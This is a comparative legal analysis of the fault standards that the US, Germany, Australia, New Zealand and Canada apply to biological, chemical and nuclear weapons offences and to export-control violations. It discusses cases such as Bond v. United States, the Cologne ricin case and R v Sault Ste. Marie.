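The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), section 175 of title 18, creates separate offences for conduct that the British act treats as one. Under subsection (a), a person who knowingly develops, makes, transfers, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life.

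The phrase "for use as a weapon" covers more than planned attacks. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines it to include acquiring or possessing an agent for anything other than protective, research or other peaceful purposes. Congress introduced this wording in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The earlier definition excluded peaceful purposes but did not state that all other purposes counted.

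The same act added subsection (b), which sets a maximum of ten years in prison for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that is "not reasonably justified" by a peaceful purpose. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the person planned to do with the agent, so the offence is useful when they find a toxin but no evidence of a plot. It would have suited Kuntal Patel's case in London, where the judge found that she had not decided between suicide and murder.

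Subsection (b) combines a subjective test with an objective one. The accused must know what he has, so a technician who keeps a mislabelled vial of toxin is not guilty. But the court decides whether the quantity is reasonably justified. A researcher who sincerely wants forty litres of toxin for an experiment could be guilty if no reasonable experiment needs that much. He could argue, relying on *Flores-Figueroa*, that the offence also requires him to know that the amount was unjustified. A prosecutor would answer that whether the amount was justified is a judgement about the facts, and that the researcher knew all the facts.

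Congress set a fault standard lower than knowledge for some breaches of the registration system for dangerous agents. A person who transfers a listed agent to someone he "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered faces up to five years in prison. A careless laboratory manager can therefore commit this offence even if the recipient has peaceful plans.

Congress made it a crime to knowingly possess or make smallpox virus without federal authority, whatever the purpose, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. This works because almost nobody has a legitimate private use for the virus. The same rule for thiodiglycol would criminalise textile companies that use it legitimately.

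### Bond v. United States

The Supreme Court considered section 229 in *Bond v. United States* (Chief Justice Roberts, 2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, on Amazon. Over about seven months, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob.

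The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. The local police took no action. Postal inspectors then installed cameras, which filmed Bond stealing mail and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car.

Federal prosecutors charged Bond with two counts of stealing mail and two of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but reserved her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison. Pennsylvania had charged her only with a minor offence over harassing phone calls and letters.

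In *Brief for the United States*, Verrilli, Carlin and colleagues argued for the government that Bond had used toxic chemicals and that injuring someone is not a peaceful purpose. Bond did not dispute that she had used them knowingly. The lawyers stressed that half a teaspoon of the arsenic compound could kill an adult who swallowed it, and that a US defence committee had studied it in 1946 as a possible chemical warfare agent. They also pointed out that the statute exempts pepper spray and other self-defence devices, an exemption that would have been unnecessary if the statute covered only warlike acts.

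In *Brief for Petitioner*, Bond's lawyers (Parrish, Conrad and colleagues, 2013) argued that Congress had not meant to cover ordinary poisonings, and that it had no constitutional power to cover them anyway. In the United States, the states deal with most crime, and the federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it. The lawyers argued that this limit would mean very little if implementing a treaty let Congress punish any malicious use of a chemical.

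All nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand, but disagreed about why. Roberts, writing for six of them, did not decide the constitutional question. He relied on the presumption that Congress does not take over the punishment of local crime unless it clearly says so, and he found no clear statement in section 229. He thought the extreme breadth of the statute's definition of a chemical weapon was a reason to doubt that Congress meant to reach such crime. He also reasoned that no ordinary speaker would say Bond had used a chemical weapon. On the government's reading, he wrote, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

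Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito rejected this interpretation and would have held the section unconstitutional. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, Justice Scalia thought that the text clearly covered Bond's conduct and that a court should not use the ordinary meaning of a term that the statute defines.

The word "knowingly" did not affect the result. Roberts mentioned the presumption that crimes require a guilty mind, but only as an example of what Congress leaves unsaid. A knowledge standard protects people who do not know the facts, and Bond knew what she was spreading and why. The parent with the vinegar also knows what is in the bottle and what it will do to the fish. Even a wilfulness requirement would not have helped Bond, because she must have known that poisoning someone is illegal.

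The case shows that a fault standard cannot make up for a definition that is too broad. If a statute defines a weapon so broadly that it includes household products, a knowledge requirement will protect very few of the people who misuse them in minor ways, and the rest will depend on prosecutors' restraint. Roberts noted that the government could identify only a handful of earlier prosecutions under section 229, most of them over terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances. One defendant had enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people.

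Congress could have narrowed the offence by requiring a terrorist purpose, and Bond's lawyers wanted the Court to read that requirement into it. Verrilli and colleagues replied that the convention bans chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so a state that poisoned one of its critics out of revenge would violate it. A terrorist-purpose requirement would also exclude a private murder with nerve gas. It might be better to define the weapon by how much harm it could do.

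Roberts did not define exactly when a chemical counts as a weapon. He suggested that the same chemicals might be weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply. Cases between that and Bond's, such as a poisoning in an office canteen, remain considerably uncertain. He also avoided deciding whether the convention covered Bond's conduct. If it does, federal law is now narrower than the treaty, though state law fills much of the gap. Pennsylvania, for example, has offences of simple assault, harassment and reckless endangerment.

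### Wilfulness in export law

As in Britain, traders who supply foreign weapons programmes are more likely to face export charges than weapons charges. The main statute for dual-use goods is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which helps the United States meet its duty under Resolution 1540 to control exports. The act's *Penalties* section in the U.S. Code sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a person who "willfully" commits a violation. Prosecutors must also prove wilfulness when they charge people under the act with smuggling AI chips.

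The leading case on wilfulness is *Bryan v. United States* (1998), about a man who sold pistols without a federal licence. He argued that prosecutors had not proved he knew about the licensing requirement. The Supreme Court held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. His use of other people to buy the guns was evidence that he knew this.

Lower courts have applied this to exports somewhat differently. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the conviction of a man who had tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia, because prosecutors had not proved he knew the scopes needed a licence. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), another appeals court upheld the conviction of a Tennessee professor who had shared data from a military drone project with foreign students. Prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that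 he knew the data were on the list of controlled items. Both cases concerned arms exports, but the statute also used the word "wilfully".

The difference matters most for a trader who does not know the rules. If she knows that the buyer will make mustard gas but believes that her shipment is legal, she has not committed an export crime. She may still have committed a much more serious crime under section 229, which covers helping someone produce a chemical weapon and requires only knowledge of the facts.

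The main argument for requiring wilfulness is that export rules are technical. Licence requirements depend on the product, the destination and the buyer, and the lists change often, so an honest exporter can break the rules without doing anything that seems wrong. The argument against it is that it rewards ignorance, because a firm that never trains its staff is less likely to employ anyone who knows that a shipment is illegal.

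### Civil penalties without fault

Congress addressed that problem with a civil penalty for any violation of the export control act or its regulations. The clause that creates the penalty does not specify a fault standard. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that an earlier export control act allowed civil penalties without proof that the exporter knew of the violation. Under the 2018 act, the Commerce Department can impose a fine after an agency hearing, revoke the exporter's licences and ban it from exporting controlled goods.

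Fault still affects the size of the penalty. The act lets the department set penalty levels according to the seriousness of the violation, the "culpability of the violator" and whether the violator cooperated in disclosing it. An exporter deceived by forged papers is liable but has a strong case for a small penalty or none.

Some civil violations do require knowledge, because the rule the exporter broke requires it. For example, the act prohibits financing or transporting goods "with knowledge" that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. Catch-all controls also often depend on what the exporter knows about the end-use. The department's regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from conscious disregard of known facts. This standard is close to recklessness, so a trader who ignores her suspicions may face a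 civil penalty even if a criminal jury would acquit her.

The act sets the maximum fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Adjusted for inflation, the fixed amount is now $374,474, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the annual adjustment, as the White House budget director explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026).

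| Violation | Fault standard | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapon, criminal | Knowledge | Any term of years; death or life imprisonment if someone dies |
| Chemical weapon, civil | Knowledge, on the balance of probabilities | $100,000 per violation |
| Biological agent for use as a weapon | Knowledge, with a purpose that is not peaceful | Life imprisonment |
| Biological agent without reasonable justification | Knowledge of what the agent is | 10 years |
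| Transfer of a listed agent to an unregistered person | Knowledge or reasonable cause to believe | 5 years |
| Export violation, criminal | Wilfulness | 20 years and $1 million |
| Export violation, civil | Usually none | $374,474 or twice the transaction value |

Whether a trader risks prison for an export violation depends on her state of mind. If she ships $50,000 worth of solvent without a required licence because she misread the control list, she faces a civil penalty of up to $374,474. If she ships it under a false label because she knows the government would refuse a licence, she faces up to 20 years in prison. The government can also seek both civil and criminal penalties. The software company Cadence Design Systems paid a civil penalty of $95 million over exports to listed companies and agreed to plead guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge.

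US authorities would have had an easy civil case against A. M. Castle, the British firm that exported aluminium to Pakistan after the British government had refused it a licence, because they would not have needed to find one person who knew about both the refusal and the shipment. They might also have been able to bring a criminal case against the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, though other courts have been reluctant to establish a guilty intention in this way.

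Civil penalties can be far larger than the £1,000 fine Castle paid. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reported a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. An official named Peters called this the statutory maximum, which implies that the shipments were worth about $126 million. Exyte Management paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies.

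Peters argued that even these maximums were too low. A fine of twice the transaction value may not deter a company that expects to escape detection most of the time. If the government catches one illegal shipment in ten, the company pays twice the value of that shipment and keeps the proceeds of the other nine. A bill announced in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. In June 2026, a senator introduced another bill to increase the civil penalties, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

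## Germany: negligence as a crime with a lower sentence

German law treats carelessness with weapons as a separate, lesser crime, and the prosecution has to prove the carelessness. This puts it between US and British law. A courier who misses obvious signs that his sealed drum contains nerve agent is not guilty under the main US chemical weapons statute, but in Britain he could face a life sentence. For most exports, Germany changed its law in 2013 and now usually punishes carelessness with an administrative fine instead.

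### Biological and chemical weapons

Section 20 of the War Weapons Control Act applies to anyone who develops, produces, trades in, acquires, transfers, imports, exports or otherwise controls a biological or chemical weapon. An intentional offender faces at least two years in prison, according to iuscomp's *War Weapons Control Act*, an unofficial English translation of the 2002 text. The maximum is 15 years, Germany's general limit for fixed prison terms. In less serious cases the range is three months to five years. If the offender was negligent, the maximum is three years and the court may impose a fine instead.

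Parliament tightened the Act in 1990, after German companies helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta. The two-year minimum already appears in a parliamentary paper from June of that year (Deutscher Bundestag, 1990). The Act's most recent amendment dates from 19 February 2025, and section 20 still has the same penalties.

The offence depends on a list of weapons annexed to the Act (*Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz*, 1961). The chemical part of the list covers only the substances it names, which include sarin, mustard gas and a few precursors, but not thiodiglycol. The biological part covers microorganisms, viruses, fungi and toxins, and introduces its examples with "insbesondere" (in particular), so they are not exhaustive. Ricin is one of the examples, and abrin is covered as a toxin even though it isn't named.

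The list also exempts substances that serve civil purposes or scientific, medical or industrial research. This protects the technician with a mislabelled vial of toxin in her freezer, because a toxin that her laboratory keeps for research isn't a weapon. The exemption doesn't protect the courier if his drum contains sarin meant for an attack. To convict him of negligence, the prosecution must prove that he failed to take the care the situation demanded and that he could have foreseen what he was carrying. German courts also consider whether he was personally capable of that care, so they may acquit an inexperienced driver where they would convict a chemicals haulier.

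The prosecution bears the burden of proof throughout. If the judges doubt that a courier acted intentionally, they can convict him only of negligence, and if they also doubt that he was negligent, they must acquit him. The negligence offence serves the same purpose as Britain's reverse burden, but a careless courier risks three years in prison instead of life.

Section 20 sets a higher fault standard for people who induce someone else to commit one of these acts or encourage such an act. Without intent, they are guilty only if they were grossly negligent. "Encourage" is a narrow translation of *fördern*, which means to further or promote and can include supplying materials. The standards may differ because someone who holds a weapon can usually find out what it is, while a supplier may be selling ordinary goods to a stranger. Under a simple negligence standard, any company that sold a pump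 to what later became a weapons factory would risk prosecution.

### What German law means by intention

Under the general rule in section 15 of the German Criminal Code, a crime requires intention unless the statute extends it to negligence. Intention includes acting on purpose, acting with knowledge, and dolus eventualis, in which a person accepts a result he foresees as possible, even if he would prefer to avoid it.

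The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, explained this in 1955 in a case about two robbers. They had worried that strangling their victim with a leather strap might kill him, so they first tried to knock him out with a sandbag. When that failed, they used the strap, and he died. The court held that the killing was intentional because they had been willing to accept his death to carry out the robbery, even though they did not want it. If they had seriously trusted that he would survive, they would only have been negligent.

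Section 20 does not specify a form of intention, so dolus eventualis is enough. The drafters of the Act excluded it in section 22a, which punishes the unlicensed carriage of war weapons between foreign countries on German ships and aircraft only if the person acts "intentionally or knowingly", and which has no negligence offence for such transport. The German word translated as "intentionally" means acting with purpose, so a shipowner who merely suspects what is in the containers is not guilty of that offence.

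German law therefore covers some people whom American law does not. Suppose a trader thinks there is a one in three chance that her customer will use her solvent to make mustard gas, and ships it anyway because she doesn't mind whether he does. She does not know of his plan, and a one in three chance is too low for wilful blindness, so a US jury should acquit her of a chemical weapons offence. German judges could find that she intentionally furthered the production of a chemical weapon, which carries at least two years in prison. In its 2011 *Afrasiabi* ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU later took a similar view of "knowingly and intentionally" in the sanctions on Iran.

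German law limits accomplice liability for ordinary business. In a 2000 case about bank employees who had helped customers move money abroad to evade tax, the Federal Court of Justice held that someone who provides a normal professional service, and merely thinks it possible that the client will use it for a crime, is usually not an accomplice. He becomes one if the risk is so high that he has plainly made it his concern to help someone inclined to commit the crime. The ruling concerned accomplices in general, but a chemical trader's lawyer would surely rely on it. The customer's request to remove the labels might then decide the case, because it makes his plans much easier to recognise.

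The sentence depends on whether the trader accepted the risk or trusted that nothing would happen, which is hard to prove. A trader who accepted the risk faces at least two years in prison unless the court finds a less serious case, while one who trusted in a good outcome faces at most three years and possibly only a fine. The judges have to infer the trader's attitude from how great the danger was, what she had been told and how she behaved, and explain their reasoning in a written judgment. Two traders who saw the same warning signs and made the same shipment could receive very different sentences if the judges conclude that one accepted the risk and the other trusted that nothing would happen.

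A trader who knows the facts but not the law has less protection in Germany than in the United States. Under section 17 of the Criminal Code, a person who did not know her conduct was illegal is excused only if she could not have avoided that mistake, and a chemical company could normally have avoided it by asking a lawyer. German courts have sometimes been more lenient about licences, finding that a person who did not know she needed one did not act intentionally.

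### The Cologne ricin case

In June 2018, police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian man, Sief Allah H., who had ordered about 3,300 castor beans and used some of them to make 84.3 milligrams of ricin. He and his German wife had planned to set off a ricin bomb in a crowd. In March 2020, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison for intentionally producing a biological weapon and for preparing a serious act of violence against the state. His wife was sentenced to eight years in June 2020.

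The two offences require intention about different things. For the offence of preparing violence, the prosecution had to prove that he was working towards an attack, even though he had not chosen a time or place. The weapons offence did not require an attack plan, but the prosecution had to prove that he knew he was making ricin, or accepted that he might be, and that he was aware of the facts that took it outside the exemption for civil purposes and research. The couple had bought bomb components and a hamster on which to test the poison, so neither point was in serious doubt. The case is therefore little guide to how section 20 applies to someone who only suspected what he was making.

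The exemption would be harder to apply to Kuntal Patel, whom a London court convicted of acquiring abrin when she was considering suicide or killing her mother. A defence lawyer could argue that poisoning a relative is a civil purpose because it is not a military one. A court would probably reject this, because the exemption sits beside one for research and seems to mean legitimate uses. But the German wording is less clear than the British phrase "peaceful purposes", which was itself difficult to interpret.

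### The 1994 Act on chemical weapons

The War Weapons List covers only the most dangerous chemicals, but the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical meant for a prohibited purpose. The government proposed a second statute to close this gap and explained its choice of fault standards in the official reasons published with the bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994).

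Section 17 of the bill punished anyone who developed, made, traded in, acquired or possessed toxic chemicals for purposes that the convention does not permit. It covered new agents not yet on the list and common industrial chemicals that can also serve as weapons. An intentional offender faced at least two years in prison, as under section 20 of the older Act. But a careless offender was guilty only if he was grossly negligent, and he faced at most three years in prison or a fine.

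The government left out simple negligence because many of these chemicals have wide civil uses, and it did not want to expose all dealings with toxic chemicals to the risk of prosecution. It kept gross negligence because intention is hard to prove, especially when the offence takes place abroad, and it thought credible enforcement of the ban required a fallback.

The first of these reasons is persuasive. A company that handles sarin knows it is dealing with a weapon and can fairly be expected to take great care, whereas a company that handles chlorine makes thousands of innocent sales. The second reason is weaker, because the difficulty of proving intention does not show that a careless person deserves prison, and some of those convicted under the fallback will have been only careless. A better justification is that gross carelessness with such chemicals is dangerous in itself, though the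 government did not make that argument.

According to the official reasons, the intentional offence also requires knowledge that the chemicals are not meant for permitted purposes. Taken literally, this would exclude dolus eventualis. But the clause does not mention knowledge, so the general rule on intention should apply, and a trader who accepted the possibility that the chemicals were not meant for permitted purposes would be guilty. A defence lawyer could still cite the reasons as evidence of what the drafters wanted.

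The section's main offence covers toxic chemicals but not their precursors. The government expected courts to deal with precursors through the offence of furthering someone else's crime. A trader who sells thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, to someone who makes the gas is therefore guilty if she accepted that he might use it for that purpose, or if she was grossly negligent in not realising it. She is not guilty under this section if she merely forgot to check the buyer's name against a warning list.

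Simple negligence did appear in section 16, which covered bans and licences for listed chemicals. Making one of the most dangerous chemicals without a licence carried up to five years in prison, or up to two if the offender was negligent. Less serious unlicensed dealings carried up to three years, or up to one for negligence. A negligent failure to submit a report or cooperate with inspectors was normally an administrative offence, with a fine of up to 50,000 marks, but it became a crime if it was likely to endanger Germany's foreign relations considerably. The drafters thus accepted simple negligence where a list or regulation set out exactly what companies had to do, and required a more serious degree of fault where the crime depended on someone's purpose.

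The bill also required companies to prevent the loss or misuse of regulated chemicals, but set no direct penalty for failing to do so. A company that failed could instead have trouble showing it was reliable enough to receive a licence.

The foreign affairs committee unanimously approved the bill in May 1994. The committee's version, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (1994), kept the gross negligence clause and the penalties, and the Act followed on 2 August 1994. A later government bill, the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023), proposed a duty to report suspicious finds to the police. The duty itself includes a negligence standard, because a company that found an unexplained listed chemical on its premises would have to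 report it if it suspected, or should have suspected, a prohibited purpose.

### Nuclear weapons and offences abroad

Section 19 of the War Weapons Control Act sets lower minimum penalties for nuclear weapons. Making, trading in or possessing a nuclear weapon, or a part specially designed for one, carries one to five years in prison. The minimum rises to two years if the offender acts for gain as part of a business or as a member of a gang, endangers Germany's security or peace between nations, or considerably endangers Germany's foreign relations. A negligent offender faces up to two years in prison or a fine, though negligence in inducing or furthering someone else's offence must again be gross.

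Because the danger increases the sentence, the court must consider the offender's state of mind about it separately. An engineer may intentionally supply a bomb component without realising that he is endangering peace between nations. If he should have realised it, he has caused the danger negligently, which carries a maximum of three years. The lower maximum makes little difference in Germany, because he has also committed the basic intentional offence, which carries a maximum of five years.

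It matters much more if he acts abroad, because section 21 extends the nuclear offences to Germans abroad only where there is one of the listed dangers to security, peace or foreign relations. The basic offence does not apply to them, so an engineer who negligently causes the danger from an office in Dubai faces at most three years under these provisions.

Section 21 applies all the biological and chemical weapons offences to Germans abroad, including the negligence offences. The 1994 bill also applied its gross negligence offence to Germans abroad, whatever the local law. A German broker in a country that punishes only knowing transfers can therefore commit a crime under German law through carelessness. He can be tried only if he comes within reach of a German court, as Gotthard Lerch did. Lerch, an engineer living in Switzerland, stood trial in Germany over Libya's nuclear programme.

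### The 2009 ruling on exports to Iran

A Frankfurt case shows that prosecutors need to prove a foreign government is developing a weapon before someone can be convicted of furthering its development. They accused a German-Iranian businessman of arranging in 2007 to supply Iran with high-speed cameras and radiation detectors that could be useful for developing nuclear weapons. In 2008 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt refused to try him on the weapons charge because a US intelligence assessment had concluded that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003.

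On 26 March 2009 the Federal Court of Justice reversed that decision. It relied on information from Germany's foreign intelligence service, which pointed to continuing work on nuclear weapons in 2007, and found the suspicion strong enough for a trial. The trial court still had to decide what the businessman had known or accepted.

The prosecution therefore had to prove both what Iran was doing and what the accused thought Iran was doing. Dolus eventualis helps only with the second. A businessman who accepts that his cameras may help build a bomb has the necessary intention, but the completed offence also requires an actual weapons project. If there was none, the prosecution could in principle charge an attempt, since German law punishes attempts at serious crimes even where success was impossible. It would then have to prove that he believed there might be a weapons project, or at least accepted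 the possibility.

### Exports after the 2013 reform

The Foreign Trade Act is the main statute for most exporters, who never deal in anything on the War Weapons List. Before 2013, it treated many intentional breaches as administrative offences, punishable only by a fine, unless they were likely to harm interests such as Germany's foreign relations. Yet even a negligent breach of the more important rules was a crime, with up to three years in prison.

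A reform that took effect on 1 September 2013 made the offender's state of mind the main test of whether a breach is a crime or an administrative offence. Intentional breaches of export bans and licence duties all became crimes. Exporting dual-use goods without a required licence carries up to five years in prison or a fine, with higher penalties for gangs and for people who do it as a business. Most negligent breaches became administrative offences, with a fine of up to €500,000. Breaches of some reporting and record-keeping duties stayed administrative offences even when intentional.

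The main exception was for arms embargoes, where gross negligence remained a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The reform also let companies avoid a fine for certain negligent breaches of procedure if they discovered the mistake themselves, reported it and took steps to prevent another. This protection doesn't cover negligently exporting goods without a licence.

The argument for the reform was that a clerk who misreads a control list should not be a criminal. The argument against it is that prosecutors can no longer fall back on a negligence charge in many of the cases where intention is hardest to prove. The government had cited the need for that fallback in 1994 to justify keeping gross negligence in the chemical weapons law. A 2024 EU directive reverses part of the change by requiring member states to criminalize seriously negligent breaches of sanctions on military and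 dual-use goods.

| Conduct | If intentional | If careless |
|---|---|---|
| Making, trading in or possessing a biological or chemical weapon on the list | At least 2 years | Negligence: up to 3 years or a fine |
| Inducing or furthering such an act | At least 2 years | Gross negligence: up to 3 years or a fine |
| Dealing in other toxic chemicals for a prohibited purpose (1994 Act) | At least 2 years | Gross negligence: up to 3 years or a fine |
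| Making, trading in or possessing a nuclear weapon, basic offence | 1 to 5 years | Negligence: up to 2 years or a fine |
| Breaching an arms embargo | 1 to 10 years | Gross negligence: up to 3 years or a fine |
| Exporting dual-use goods without a licence | Up to 5 years or a fine | Negligence: administrative fine of up to €500,000 |

No rule in the table imposes liability without fault, so a trader who is deceived by forged papers despite careful checks commits neither a crime nor an administrative offence. She may still lose the goods, because under section 24 of the War Weapons Control Act the state must confiscate war weapons connected with an offence if the country's welfare requires it, even when the offender was not at fault.

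### Companies

German courts cannot convict companies of crimes, because under German law only a human being can be guilty. Instead, if a manager commits a crime in breach of the company's duties, the authorities can fine the company under the Administrative Offences Act. The maximum fine is €10 million for an intentional crime and €5 million for a negligent one, but the authorities can exceed these limits to take away the company's profit from the crime.

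Managers also commit an administrative offence if they intentionally or negligently fail to supervise the business and an employee commits a violation that proper supervision would have prevented or made much less likely. This offence would have fit the case of A. M. Castle, the British aluminium exporter, in which prosecutors could not prove that any one person had the necessary knowledge and intent. German authorities could have asked why the managing director had no system for telling his sales staff about licence refusals. If they proved he was negligent, they could have fined both him and the company.

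## Australia, New Zealand, Canada, France and India: recklessness written in, or fault left unstated

German law sets out separate levels of fault for weapons offences, each with its own range of sentences. New Zealand's act is much briefer, using only the phrase "intentionally or recklessly". Australia originally used the same phrase but later deleted half of it, with uncertain effect. The main chemical weapons prohibitions of Canada, France and India don't mention fault, so judges there have to find the standard in general criminal law.

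### Recklessness in New Zealand and Australia

As passed, section 12 of Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1994) made it an offence, punishable by life imprisonment, to make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons "intentionally or recklessly", or to assist anyone in an activity that the convention forbids to states. New Zealand's parliament adopted almost the same list and the same fault words two years later, and a note under section 6 of its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* (New Zealand Legislation, 2012) refers readers to the Australian section for comparison.

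A recklessness standard can cover a trader who suspects that her buyer wants thiodiglycol for mustard gas and ships it without asking. In *Cameron v R* (2017), a drugs case, New Zealand's Supreme Court held that a person is reckless if they recognise a real possibility that the relevant facts exist and act unreasonably in going ahead. A jury could find that the trader met this test and convict her of assisting the buyer. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment or a fine of NZ$1 million.

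Under New Zealand's ordinary rules on accomplices, a helper is guilty only if she knows the essential facts of the crime and means to help. Section 6 makes the helper an offender in her own right and lowers the standard to recklessness.

The New Zealand act sets different fault standards for different offences. Making or keeping a chemical in the convention's Schedule 1 (nerve agents, mustard gas and others with few peaceful uses) without official consent is an offence if done intentionally or recklessly, and carries up to a year in prison. Obstructing an international inspector is an offence only if done "wilfully". Section 10, which bans importing or exporting any listed chemical without consent, states no fault standard, although the maximum sentence is also a year.

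A New Zealand court would probably not require the prosecution to prove fault under section 10. In *Civil Aviation Department v MacKenzie* (1983), a case about dangerous flying, the Court of Appeal held that people accused of this kind of public welfare offence can avoid conviction by proving a total absence of fault. Under that rule, an exporter who never checked the list would be guilty, but one who relied on a convincing forgery of the official consent could be acquitted if she proved that she had taken all reasonable care.

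Australia has removed the words "or recklessly" from section 12 of its chemical weapons act. In the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (2016), a compilation of the law as of 5 March 2016, the section contains only "intentionally". Parliament amended the section in 2001 and 2007, and a 2006 book chapter already quotes the shorter version, so Parliament probably removed the words in 2001. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the act as still in force, with its latest compilation dated 14 October 2024.

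Faiza Patel King, who was a senior policy officer at the OPCW, wrote in her chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that she found it surprising that Australia punished only intentional acts. She accepted that a state has to follow its own rules on fault when it extends the treaty's prohibitions to private persons, but suggested that it might have been appropriate to cover reckless conduct too.

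Recklessness may still apply, because the 2001 amending act also added section 11A, which applies the general principles of Australia's Criminal Code to the chemical weapons offences. The Code divides an offence into conduct, results and circumstances. Where a statute doesn't specify a fault standard, the Code requires intention for conduct and recklessness for results and circumstances. A person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably take it.

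When a trader hands over a drum that is a chemical weapon, handing it over is the conduct, and its being a chemical weapon is a circumstance. If "intentionally" in section 12 describes only the conduct, the Code applies recklessness to the circumstance by default. The trader would be guilty if she meant to hand over the drum and was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it was a weapon. If "intentionally" describes the whole phrase, she would have to believe that the drum was a weapon, because the Code defines intention about a circumstance as believing that it exists.

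Both readings are plausible. The history supports recklessness, since the title of the 2001 act describes its purpose as the "Application of Criminal Code", which suggests a technical update rather than a decision to exempt reckless traders. The text supports the stricter requirement of belief. The Code would have required intention for the conduct anyway, so "intentionally" adds nothing to section 12 unless it also covers the circumstance. A defence lawyer would also argue that courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, especially when the sentence is life imprisonment.

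*Australian legal obligations*, a web page from the foreign ministry (DFAT), adds to the confusion by telling companies that the act bans weapons activities, including assisting others with them, "whether intentionally or not". This is hard to reconcile with section 12, because even the broader reading requires the conduct to be intentional. A company that believed the page would take more care than the act requires, but a prosecutor could not rely on the page.

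The Australian act has its own rules for companies, which let prosecutors prove a company's state of mind by showing that a director, employee or agent carried out the conduct and had that state of mind. This would not have helped prosecutors in the case of A. M. Castle, the British aluminium exporter, because the act does not let them combine one person's conduct with another's knowledge.

An individual employer, such as a sole trader, can be guilty because of what her employee did and knew, unless she proves that she took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The court cannot imprison her, however, if she would have been innocent without this rule. Britain's Biological Weapons Act has no such limit for negligent directors.

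### Biological weapons under the Australian Criminal Code

Australia's Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 is close to the British act of 1974. In a report on Resolution 1540, published by the United Nations, the Australian government cites section 8 of the act as its restriction on developing and producing these weapons. The section follows the treaty's wording and adds no word requiring fault. Australia's Criminal Code nevertheless protects the technician with the mislabelled vial of toxin, because its general principles have applied to every federal offence since December 2001. A British court would have to rely on the presumption of a guilty mind to protect the technician.

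The technician means to keep the vial, so the prosecution can prove intention for the conduct. It must also prove that she was reckless about the circumstance that the vial contains a toxin of a type and quantity with no peaceful justification. If the label said "saline" and she had no reason to doubt it, she is not guilty.

The Code also affects a researcher who sincerely wants forty litres of toxin for an experiment. He knows what he has, but a conviction may also require fault about the lack of justification. If a court treats that lack as a circumstance, the prosecution must prove that he was aware of a substantial risk that no peaceful purpose could justify so much. An Australian court would then acquit a researcher who was honestly sure of his calculations, but a US court might convict him.

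### Canada and the three classes of offence

Section 6 of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*, in the Minister of Justice's consolidation (2013), says that "no person shall" develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a chemical weapon, or assist anyone in an activity the convention forbids states to undertake. Sections 7 to 10 ban the use of riot control agents in warfare and unauthorised dealings in listed chemicals. None of these sections specifies a level of fault. A single penalty clause covers every breach of the act, with a maximum of five years in prison and a fine of C$500,000.

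The leading case on silent statutes is *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978). The city of Sault Ste. Marie in Ontario had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish. The contractor buried it beside a creek, which became polluted, and prosecutors charged the city with causing or permitting the pollution. The provincial statute did not specify a mental element. Justice Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court, divided offences into three classes:

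- **Full mens rea offences**, for which the prosecution must prove that the accused acted intentionally or recklessly, knowing the relevant facts or wilfully blind to them.
- **Strict liability offences**, for which the prosecution proves only the act, but the accused can escape by proving that he took all reasonable care or made a reasonable mistake of fact.
- **Absolute liability offences**, for which even reasonable care is no defence.

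Dickson's term "strict liability" is confusing, because the outcome still depends on whether the accused took reasonable care. The rule combines a negligence standard with a reverse burden of proof, so "due diligence offence" is a clearer name.

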